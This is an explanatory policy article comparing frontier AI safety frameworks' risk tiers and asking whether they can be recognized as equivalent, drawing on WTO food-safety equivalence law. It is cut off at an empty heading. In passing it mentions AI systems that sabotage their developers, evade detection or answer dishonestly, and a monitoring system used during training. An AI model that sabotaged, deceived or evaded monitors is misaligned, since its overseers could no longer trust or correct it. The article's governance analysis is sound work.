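# Mutual Recognition of Frontier AI Risk Tiers: Can Different Safety Frameworks Be Declared Equivalent Without Being Harmonized?

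## Risk tiers, and what it means to recognize someone else's

Companies that build the most capable AI models sort them into risk tiers by how dangerous they could be. A company tests a new model for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, assigns it a tier based on the results, and applies that tier's protective measures. Each company has drawn its own tiers, and several governments now have laws about them. Mutual recognition would allow one company, regulator or state to accept another's tier in place of its own while both keep their own rules. Governments have made such arrangements for decades for trade in goods such as food and machinery. Whether they can work for AI is unsettled, partly because the tiers are so new and partly because the tiers concern harms that have mostly not happened yet.

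### How a tier works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Each tier in a framework starts from a capability threshold, which describes an ability that requires the developer to strengthen its protection. The tier also includes the evidence the developer uses to judge whether a model has that ability, and the safeguards that follow if it does: misuse filters, access limits, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could use to run the model).

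For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" tier for biological and chemical risk if it can give "novice" actors, people with basic relevant technical training, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Only help beyond what novices could have got from the tools of 2021 counts. The tier's text appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

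To find out, a developer might put expert-level questions to the model and compare its answers with those of specialists. It might also run an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a task with and without the model. Testers have to try to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation, because a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI then decides whether the results show that the model has crossed the threshold. If they do, OpenAI cannot release the model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and it must have suitable security controls in place while development continues. At the tier above, "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release.

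Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that required positive proof would have put the same model, with the same test results, in a lower tier, even if its threshold were worded identically. Comparing tiers therefore requires comparing the standards of evidence as well as the wording.

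*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes these frameworks as "if-then" structures, in which a model's having a certain ability triggers certain measures. Developers set the trigger before the ability exists so that they adopt safeguards neither too early nor too late. According to the Forum, most frameworks also contain a later checkpoint. Once a model has crossed a capability threshold and safeguards are in place, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model. Two companies can therefore agree that a model is dangerous but disagree about whether it is safe to release with its safeguards.

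### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework within months.

The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea, where sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments. They included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. In the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Companies could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate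 of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model, and this freedom explains much of the present variety among frameworks.

By December 2025, METR had counted twenty signatories and twelve published frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, nine contain capability thresholds, and seven include a commitment to full elicitation. By METR's count, the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, so another party has little in them to match with its own tiers.

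Lawmakers have since taken up risk tiers. In the European Union, the AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) presents the Code as a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet those duties, and most large Western developers have signed it. A company that follows the safety chapter must write a framework with measurable risk tiers, at least one of which its model has not yet reached. Before release, it must also decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. That margin has to allow for weak elicitation and for safeguards that users get around, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these providers since 2 August 2026.

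California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, traces the act's framework requirements directly to the Californian text. The Illinois legislature passed a third law in June 2026, which requires developers to publish a framework starting in 2028.

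Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized". They define catastrophic risk almost identically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But the laws harmonize only the duty to have a framework. Developers in all three states still define their own tiers, as they do under the European Code.

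### Harmonization, equivalence and mutual recognition

Bicycle helmets can illustrate the differences between these terms. Suppose one country requires every helmet to have a foam liner at least 25 millimetres thick. Its neighbour has no rule about foam but limits the force a helmet may let through when dropped from two metres.

Harmonization means that different parties adopt the same rule, or the same minimum rule with a shared way of measuring it. The two countries might both switch to the drop test. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Companies would share a minimum threshold and a measuring procedure, and every company could set stricter thresholds internally.

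Equivalence is a finding that a different rule achieves the protection one's own rule is meant to achieve. The foam country might study its neighbour's test, conclude that helmets which pass it protect riders at least as well as 25 millimetres of foam, and admit them. Neither country changes its law. But first the foam country has to work out how much protection its foam rule was supposed to give, which it may never have written down. That amount, expressed as the risk a party is willing to accept, is its level of protection. The finding applies in only one direction. Some thick helmets crack when dropped, so the neighbour may have good reason not to admit helmets that meet the foam rule.

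Mutual recognition is an agreement in which each side accepts the other's rules, or the other's tests, in place of its own. If two countries accept each other's rules, a helmet that is legal in one is legal in the other, even if its foam liner doesn't meet the other's standard. If they accept only each other's tests, every helmet must still meet the foam standard of the country where it is sold, but a laboratory in the other country may test the liner and issue the certificate. Trade lawyers call such testing, inspection or certification "conformity assessment". A party that accepts foreign tests must trust that the laboratory is competent and honest, and one that accepts foreign rules must also believe that those rules require enough protection.

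The same distinction applies to AI. A European regulator would be recognizing a test if it kept every European requirement but accepted a British government institute's evaluation of a model as proof that the developer had met one of them. If it instead treated a tier in a foreign framework as equivalent to a European one, it would be accepting someone else's judgement about which abilities are dangerous, how much evidence is enough and which safeguards suffice.

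Illinois law will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, but California and New York law will not. Illinois could readily accept California's rule about what a framework must contain and still have no reason to accept California's proof that a developer follows it.

### Who would recognize whom

The recognizing party is the one that relies on another's tier or test instead of its own. For AI tiers, it could be a developer, a regulator or a state, and the benefits and dangers differ in each case.

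Between two developers, recognition would save little testing, since each mostly tests its own models. The exception is a company such as Microsoft or Amazon, which has its own framework and also sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service. Recognition would help more by making developers' claims comparable and making developers more willing to hold back. Google DeepMind writes that its framework will reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A developer that delays a release while it builds safeguards loses ground to any rival that does not. If it knew that the rival's tier would require a halt at a comparable point, it could wait with less risk of falling behind. Without that knowledge, as Anterola and colleagues argue, a company can claim to honour much the same commitments as its competitors while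 using a weaker trigger, which puts pressure on the others to match it.

A developer can do damage by wrongly judging a rival's risk tier to be equivalent to its own, or by wrongly judging it to be weaker. If it accepts a weaker tier as equivalent, it may treat the rival's release as the new baseline. The Frontier Model Forum calls the result "risk creep," in which several developers each measure only the risk they add to what is already available, no single addition crosses a threshold, and the total keeps rising. Some frameworks, including OpenAI's, also allow a developer to relax its safeguards when a rival has released a comparable model without comparable protection. A developer that wrongly judged a rival's safeguards to be inferior could then lower its own without justification.

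Recognition between a regulator and a developer goes one way. The regulator may accept the company's tiers as a means of satisfying the law, but the company cannot replace the law's requirements with its own judgement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes how the law divides the work. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. The regulator avoids writing thresholds that could be out of date within a year, and the developer may be able to write one framework for California, New York and Europe.

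However, because the law lets companies set their own tiers, a regulator with several compliant frameworks has several different sets of tiers. It eventually has to judge whether they protect the public equally well, even if no statute mentions equivalence. If it wrongly accepts a weak tier as equivalent, that tier gains the same standing as one set by law, and rivals whose tiers are more expensive to meet have a reason to copy it. Most of the harm falls on the public, which had no part in setting the tier.

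States have the most to gain from sharing tests. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has undergone appropriate safety testing before they allow its deployment. If each government ran its own tests, developers would repeat similar work for every market, and some governments could not do the testing at all. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Recognition would also matter to governments that wanted to slow development together. If two states agreed to halt work at a given tier, they would need to know that their tiers marked the same point, or one would stop while the other carried on.

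Errors would also do the most harm here. A developer could seek its assessment in the most lenient state and then enter every market that recognizes it, exposing people in a strict country to risks their own government had never examined. That government might also be slow to learn of the failure, because fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

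So far states have aimed at harmonization. The day after the companies signed at Seoul, 27 nations and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, and according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China took part in the talks but is not on the list of signatories. The Chinese researcher Yi Zeng had asked for something looser, saying in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the release that announced the company commitments, that thresholds "need to be interoperable". Two and a half years later Zeng co-led the World Internet Conference's study, which still lists comparable and reviewable evaluation evidence among the things countries have to build.

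A single set of thresholds would make recognition unnecessary. Anterola and colleagues want at least a common minimum, because many current thresholds are too different or too hard to audit for outsiders to compare. The argument for recognition is that it is hard to settle on the right rule in time. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad policy if they regulate early and leave society exposed if they regulate late, because AI changes so quickly. If frameworks can stay different, developers can keep revising their thresholds as they learn, and no regulator has to wait for all the others.

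A country that requires foam helmets can settle its doubts about another country's helmets by dropping a few. Nobody can run the corresponding experiment on a threshold for biological weapons, so a claim that two tiers protect equally well has to rest on an indirect measure that both sides accept. Agreeing on that measure is already a step towards harmonization. It is unclear whether anyone can soundly declare two tiers equivalent while the frameworks around them stay different, and how much the parties would first need to have in common.

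## How the tiers of different frameworks differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that can do AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set them for cyberattacks. The three frameworks differ much more in their wording than in their outline, which is similar enough that their tiers could seem equivalent.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and is still the current version on the company's list, last updated on 2 December. OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because the framework no longer fits the systems the company now builds, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but it does not appear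 to have published a replacement. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and Anterola and colleagues still used that version for their comparison in July 2026.

The table paraphrases these three versions and lines up the thresholds that come closest to each other.

| | Anthropic, v3.4 | OpenAI, v2 | Google DeepMind, v3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to the tools of 2021 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
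| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stands in for the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | No separate tier |
| Cyberattack, lower tier | None | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
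| Cyberattack, upper tier | None | Critical: without human intervention, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks given only a goal | None |
| AI as a research assistant | None | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | None |
| Faster AI progress | Progress doubles, and automation plausibly explains much of it | Critical: a model generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Use of the model has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates |
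| Full automation of AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Critical: a superhuman research-scientist agent | Could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

Even matching up the tiers of different frameworks takes judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI treat speeding up AI research and fully automating it as two ways of crossing one threshold, while Google DeepMind has a separate level for each. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI only studies as a possible future category.

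### Abilities, outcomes and scores

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by a model's abilities. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, whatever damage follows. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by an outcome, a severe rise in expected harm. Testers can demonstrate an ability by watching a model break into a practice network. To demonstrate the outcome, they would also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do.

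Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's. For example, if criminal gangs already break into more companies than they can extort, because negotiating a ransom takes weeks, a model that automated break-ins would meet OpenAI's wording but might add little harm.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that an organization relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors. The same model could cross the threshold in one company but not in another that gave it less access.

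xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which contains limits on test scores. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. To guard against losing control of AI, it also required the model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.

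Outsiders can check a limit like this far more easily than they can check whether help to novices is "meaningful". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes, in a table comparing eight developers' policies, that the European Code of Practice requires clear and measurable thresholds. xAI's thresholds are very measurable. But its limit on restricted queries concerns how a model behaves when its safeguards are working, whereas OpenAI's High tier concerns what the model can do. A model that could design a new pathogen would satisfy xAI's limit as long as it refused 96 such requests in every 100, and anyone who got around the refusals could then use its full ability. xAI's answer rate and OpenAI's tier can't be converted into each other, because either can change without the other changing.

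The Future of Life Institute's table cites a framework for each of the five American and British developers it covers, but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Two other Chinese organizations, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The framework sets two lines for each risk. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning, and the developer should then strengthen safeguards and deploy the model only under controlled conditions. Crossing the red line means the risk is intolerable, and the developer should suspend development or deployment.

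The Chinese framework's yellow and red lines resemble OpenAI's High and Critical tiers only in the number of levels. A model at High is already dangerous enough that OpenAI will not release it without strong safeguards, while the yellow line warns that a model is getting closer to a red line. OpenAI also assigns its tiers to the model itself, whereas the Chinese framework jointly assesses the setting in which the model runs, the source of the threat, and the abilities that make the threat possible. The same model can therefore presumably be in the yellow zone in one setting and in the green zone, which allows routine deployment, in another.

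### Who gets help, and compared with what

For known weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI both consider help given to nearly the same kind of person, someone with a basic technical background (Anthropic's example is an undergraduate science or engineering degree), but they differ on what the model must help that person do. A model reaches OpenAI's High tier if it helps novices create a known threat. Anthropic's threshold requires that the model help them create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it, and that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that could teach novices to grow a known pathogen but not to spread it would be at High for OpenAI and arguably below Anthropic's threshold.

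The gap is wider for novel weapons. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can take the place of a world-leading specialist, one of a few hundred, whom a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes would normally need to recruit. A model crosses OpenAI's threshold if it enables a single expert to develop something highly dangerous and new, but the threshold doesn't define "expert". If the word means one of those few hundred specialists, a model could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's by bringing a funded team up to the specialists' present level without enabling the specialists to do anything more. If it means anyone with a relevant doctorate, the two thresholds may be nearly the same.

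OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not specify who is using the model, which is a common omission. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes developers for not making clear whether they mean a novice or an expert. A company that tests only novices can underestimate the danger, since a model too difficult for a beginner to use may still greatly increase what professionals can do. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with the law, repeats most of the High cyber wording but specifies substantial help to "small organizations".

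The frameworks also differ in the baseline they use to judge whether a model helps. For known weapons, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's threshold gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For cyberattacks, according to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's thresholds themselves state no baseline.

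The choice of baseline can change the result even when the model stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a certain toxin with the tools of 2021, 2 percent with the AI models of 2023 and 5 percent with a new model. The new model multiplies the chance by 5 relative to the 2021 tools, by 2.5 relative to the 2023 models, and by only 1.25 relative to a rival's product that already gives novices a 4 percent chance.

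Many developers compare a new model with whatever is already available. *Toward Risk Thresholds* finds that most frameworks measure whether the model "uniquely" enables a harmful outcome, relative to existing open or closed models. Because this baseline moves as new models are released, it allows the risk creep that worries the Frontier Model Forum. Fixing the baseline at a set date prevents this, but the comparison becomes more artificial every year, because a trial's control group can't use anything invented since.

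For AI research, the baselines are rates of progress. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling and OpenAI's of a fivefold speed-up can't be compared directly, because the companies measure different things against different baselines. Anthropic measures progress in the overall capabilities of AI, and compares it both with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. OpenAI measures the time between models, using the step from o1 to o3 as its example, and compares it with 2024.

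Even "doubling" was ambiguous in Anthropic's version 3.0, where it could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic rewrote the definition in April 2026 to make clear that it meant progress. The two differ because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily yield twice as much progress. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power grows ninefold in a baseline year, so two such years of progress in one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

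### What a tier sets off

OpenAI's "High" tier requires different safeguards for different capabilities. A model that reaches High in biology and chemistry needs security controls against theft and, before release, safeguards against misuse. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For self-improvement, High requires only the security controls. Another developer that matched its own tier to OpenAI's High would therefore have to specify the capability.

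In every category, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at that tier for cybersecurity, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. The practical requirements of Critical therefore depend on decisions OpenAI made after it published version 2, and anyone who accepted the tier based on the 2025 text would have expected something different.

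One of OpenAI's most expensive new safeguards doesn't depend on a tier. Constantin describes a monitoring system that samples every token (fragment of text) a model processes, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and takes roughly 20 percent extra computing power. OpenAI requires it during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for every model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Other companies could not easily adopt that threshold, because they would have to work out whether their own models were as capable as Sol.

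The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that some developers commit to deleting a model's weights in the worst case, while others commit only to pausing development. Frameworks also vary, it finds, in the size of the buffer between the test result that prompts action and the threshold itself. A lenient threshold with a large buffer can prompt action as early as a strict one with a small buffer, so a framework can be stricter or more lenient than the wording of its thresholds suggests.

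Anthropic has changed its framework the most. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the original policy paired each capability level with required measures, called an AI Safety Level, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time. Since the rewrite of February 2026, each threshold has come with two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. For known chemical and biological weapons, it plans to at least maintain its existing protections, including software that screens conversations for dangerous content, special access for trusted users, and rewards for people who find holes in the protections.

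In the other column, Anthropic recommends that every developer in the industry make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. For known weapons, the developer should argue that using the product or stealing the weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic names measures this will probably require, such as restrictions that are hard to get around, but they are not a checklist. For novel weapons, the argument must also hold against well-resourced attackers, which Anthropic thinks would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale by the research organization RAND.

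This may make equivalence easier to consider in principle. A developer that has to show that the risk is low can use any measure that works, whereas one that had to install a certain filter could not easily show that another measure was just as good. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic's framework is the most flexible of the three, so it leaves the most to whoever judges the argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to do the judging. Where national regulators do it, Anthropic wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence.

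Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, though it has promised to follow them in some circumstances if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. A regulator that accepted Anthropic's tier based on those recommendations would be relying on protections that Anthropic has not unconditionally promised.

### Tiers with no counterpart

The gaps between frameworks are clearest in cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues think a common threshold is feasible for OpenAI's High tier and Google DeepMind's only cyber tier, since both describe large-scale attacks on defended targets. They currently see no prospect of harmonizing OpenAI's Critical tier, which has no equivalent in the other two frameworks. Mutual recognition is also difficult here. Google DeepMind could accept an OpenAI finding of Critical as proof that a model had crossed its own threshold,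 but a model at High might have crossed it too, so Google DeepMind's single tier would not distinguish a tool that scales up familiar attacks from one that can find unknown flaws across many critical systems by itself.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed cyberattacks among the abilities that might need stronger safeguards but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. It then dropped the category without settling the question. Anthropic does have cyber tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's SB 53 and which also sets tiers for weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The company treats this as its legal framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what best practice should be.

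OpenAI also keeps two documents, and their tiers do not always agree. For weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 of its Governance Framework repeat the wording of High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework. For AI research, the criteria differ. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High for self-improvement by being useful enough to researchers. The Governance Framework puts self-improvement under loss of control, where a Tier 2 model must also be able to evade detection reliably. A model that was very useful to researchers but could not reliably evade detection would therefore reach High in one document and fall short of Tier 2 in the other. Anyone who proposes to recognize a company's tiers has to say which of its frameworks they mean.

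In other areas, Anthropic's framework covers more than OpenAI's. OpenAI has no tier matching Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions. It lists a model's ability to undermine its safeguards as a subject for research, and requires protection against it only once the model has reached High or Critical for a different capability. OpenAI's threshold for automated research covers only AI research, while Anthropic's extends in principle to energy, robotics and weapons development, although its tests concentrate on AI for now.

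### Shared elements, unequal tiers

The same components recur across the twelve published frameworks. METR counted nine with capability thresholds, nine with conditions for halting deployment, eight with conditions for halting development and nine with requirements about how often to test. All twelve include some way of holding the company to account. These counts show only whether an element is present, and METR stresses that "each policy is unique".

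*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the quality of the elements in each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have reached only 52 percent. Nearly every framework lacked a numerical risk tolerance, a stated threshold for pausing development and a systematic search for unknown risks.

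The missing pause thresholds are consistent with METR's count of eight frameworks that have conditions for halting development. A company can promise to stop if its safeguards prove inadequate, which METR would count, without naming the capability at which it would stop. A competitor needs to know that capability to judge whether both companies would halt at a comparable point.

The scores do not show whether two tiers are equal either. They measure how thoroughly a company has documented its risk management, so a framework with a carefully justified but very permissive threshold could outscore one with a strict threshold and little explanation. Two companies could also both score 30 percent by doing well on entirely different criteria. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

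Two developers could both have a biological threshold, test every six months, refuse to release a dangerous model without safeguards and report to their boards, yet measure risk against different baselines. One might compare novices using the model with novices using 2021 tools, while the other compares the model with its rivals' latest products. The two would look identical in METR's count and might score similarly on the 65 criteria. But a new model only slightly better than its rivals could require months of safeguard work at the first company and none at the second. Whether the second company is reckless or the first needlessly strict depends on how much risk each meant to accept, and almost no developer has quantified that.

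## The level-of-protection test in trade law

Food regulators have long had to compare rules that differ as much as AI tiers do. One country might require cheesemakers to pasteurize their milk, while another lets them use raw milk if they age the cheese for months and test it for bacteria. Comparing the rules doesn't show which cheese is safer, so World Trade Organization (WTO) law starts with the importing country's level of protection, the amount of risk it accepts from cheese. The exporting country can then try to prove that its method keeps the risk within that amount.

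### What the agreements require

The strongest duty is in Article 4 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which covers rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. A country must accept a foreign measure that differs from its own if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that the measure achieves the level of protection the importing country has chosen. Until then, the importing country can refuse the measure. The exporting country must let the importing country's officials inspect and test on request.

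Article 4 also obliges countries to consult, when asked, about wider agreements on equivalence. They do not have to reach one.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers most other product rules, such as those for toys and machinery, imposes a weaker duty. Under Article 2.7, a country must give "positive consideration" to accepting a foreign regulation as equivalent if it is satisfied that the regulation adequately fulfils the objectives of its own regulations. The exporter has to satisfy the importing government, which has more discretion to refuse than under the food agreement.

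Article 6 of the same agreement covers conformity assessment. Countries must accept the results of foreign testing and certification "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own, as long as they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. They can first ask for proof that the foreign laboratories are competent. Article 6 also encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements on testing, such as the one between the EU and the United States.

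For services, Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services allows, but does not require, a country to recognise the licences or qualifications that another country grants to, say, accountants. A country may do so by agreement or on its own initiative. It must then give other countries an adequate opportunity to negotiate similar terms or to show that their licences deserve the same treatment, and it may not use recognition to discriminate between countries.

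The food agreement covers only risks from food, pests and disease, so no government could use it to make another accept an AI risk tier. Access to a model over the internet is arguably more like a service than a product, which would put AI under the most permissive of these trade rules. The food agreement is still the most useful precedent, because it defines most clearly what the two sides have to compare.

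Equivalence has been rare even under the WTO's Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, count 36 recognition decisions since 1995 and only eleven formal notifications to the WTO committee that oversees the agreement, eight of them from the United States. Of the 575 trade concerns governments had raised in the committee, 57 involved equivalence, most often in complaints by developing countries about developed ones.

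Delev and Greaves Siew blame the structure of the duty more than the technical difficulty of proof. Because the exporter must prove its case first, the importing country in effect has a right to refuse. It also has a reason to refuse, since each acceptance can bring further requests. Once it has recognized one exporter, it cannot arbitrarily turn away another that offers equally good evidence. A regulator that accepted one AI developer's tier could likewise expect requests from that developer's rivals.

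Recognition has worked best between countries that already had much in common. New Zealand and Australia recognize each other's food standards, but they had already aligned many of their rules. European Union member states accept each other's goods with few restrictions, and they share a court that can enforce this. Both examples suggest that recognition tends to follow partial harmonization, though they can't show that it must.

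### Stating a level of protection

A country's level of protection is separate from the measure it uses to achieve that level. The WTO's Appellate Body drew this distinction in 1998 in *Australia – Salmon*, a dispute over Australia's ban on uncooked Canadian salmon. As Delev and Greaves Siew explain, the Appellate Body held that each country has an implicit duty to determine its level of protection. The level may be a number or a description, but it can't be so vague that nobody could apply the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures. If a country hasn't set a level, a WTO panel may infer one from the measures the country applies.

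The Appellate Body's standard for describing a level of protection is not very demanding. It accepted Australia's stated aim of reducing risk to "very low levels", without insisting on zero risk, as Australia's level of protection.

The test is harder to apply when a country's own measure falls short of its stated goal. Suppose a country aims for no more than one serious illness per 10 million servings of cheese, but pasteurization, as its dairies practise it, results in three. An exporter's aged cheese also results in three. On a literal reading of Article 4, the importing country could refuse the foreign cheese for missing a target that its own cheese also misses.

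Delev and Greaves Siew argue against that reading, partly because it would let countries set ambitious goals simply to keep imports out. The WTO committee took the same view in its 2001 decision on how to apply Article 4 (collected in WTO 2021). If the foreign measure has "the same effect" as the importer's own in achieving the objective, the importer should recognize it. The importer has to close the gap between its goal and its practice separately. For AI, this would stop a developer from holding rivals to a safety standard that its own safeguards do not meet.

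### From request to decision

The most detailed procedure is in the 2003 *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body that sets international food standards. In the cheese example, the exporting country begins by naming the rule it wants to replace, pasteurization, and asking the importer for the reason behind it. It must still meet the importer's other rules.

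The importing country then explains the purpose of pasteurization and the danger it addresses, such as *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections. Under the WTO committee's decision, the country should also state its level of protection and provide either the risk assessment behind the rule or a justification based on an international standard.

A goal expressed in illnesses per serving is difficult to check directly, because the illnesses can't be counted before people eat the cheese. The two countries therefore need something they can measure, which Codex calls an "objective basis of comparison". The importer should specify it as precisely as possible, and ideally both sides should agree on it. Here it might be the amount of *Listeria* in a gram of finished cheese. Codex expects a numerical comparison for specific requirements like this one, and a qualitative comparison for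 a country's food laws or the organization of its inspectorate.

Next, the exporter submits evidence that ageing and testing leave no more *Listeria* in the cheese than pasteurization does. Under the WTO committee's decision, the importing country should normally respond to a request within six months. If it has doubts, it should explain them early and, if possible, suggest how to resolve them. The exporter can then add data or change its proposal. The importer should allow for uncertainty in the data. It should also consider all the substitute's expected health effects, because a chemical wash that killed the bacteria could leave a harmful residue.

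Under the Codex guidelines, an importing country that refuses to recognize equivalence has to give its reasons. If it accepts, each side should promptly tell the other about significant changes to its system that could affect the finding.

Experience with a product makes the process much shorter. A country that has imported the same cheese for years shouldn't ask again for information it already has, and it can't suspend imports merely because the exporting country has asked for recognition. An importing country without that experience has to examine more of the foreign control system. Most governments would have no such experience with a foreign AI framework.

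Governments are still arguing over the wording of these guidelines. In September 2024, according to the food-law specialist Leprêtre, a Codex committee sent back for rewriting a draft that would merge three of its texts on equivalence. Delegates had added a paragraph to make clear that one country can recognize another's measures without being recognized in return.

### Poultry, shellfish and organic food

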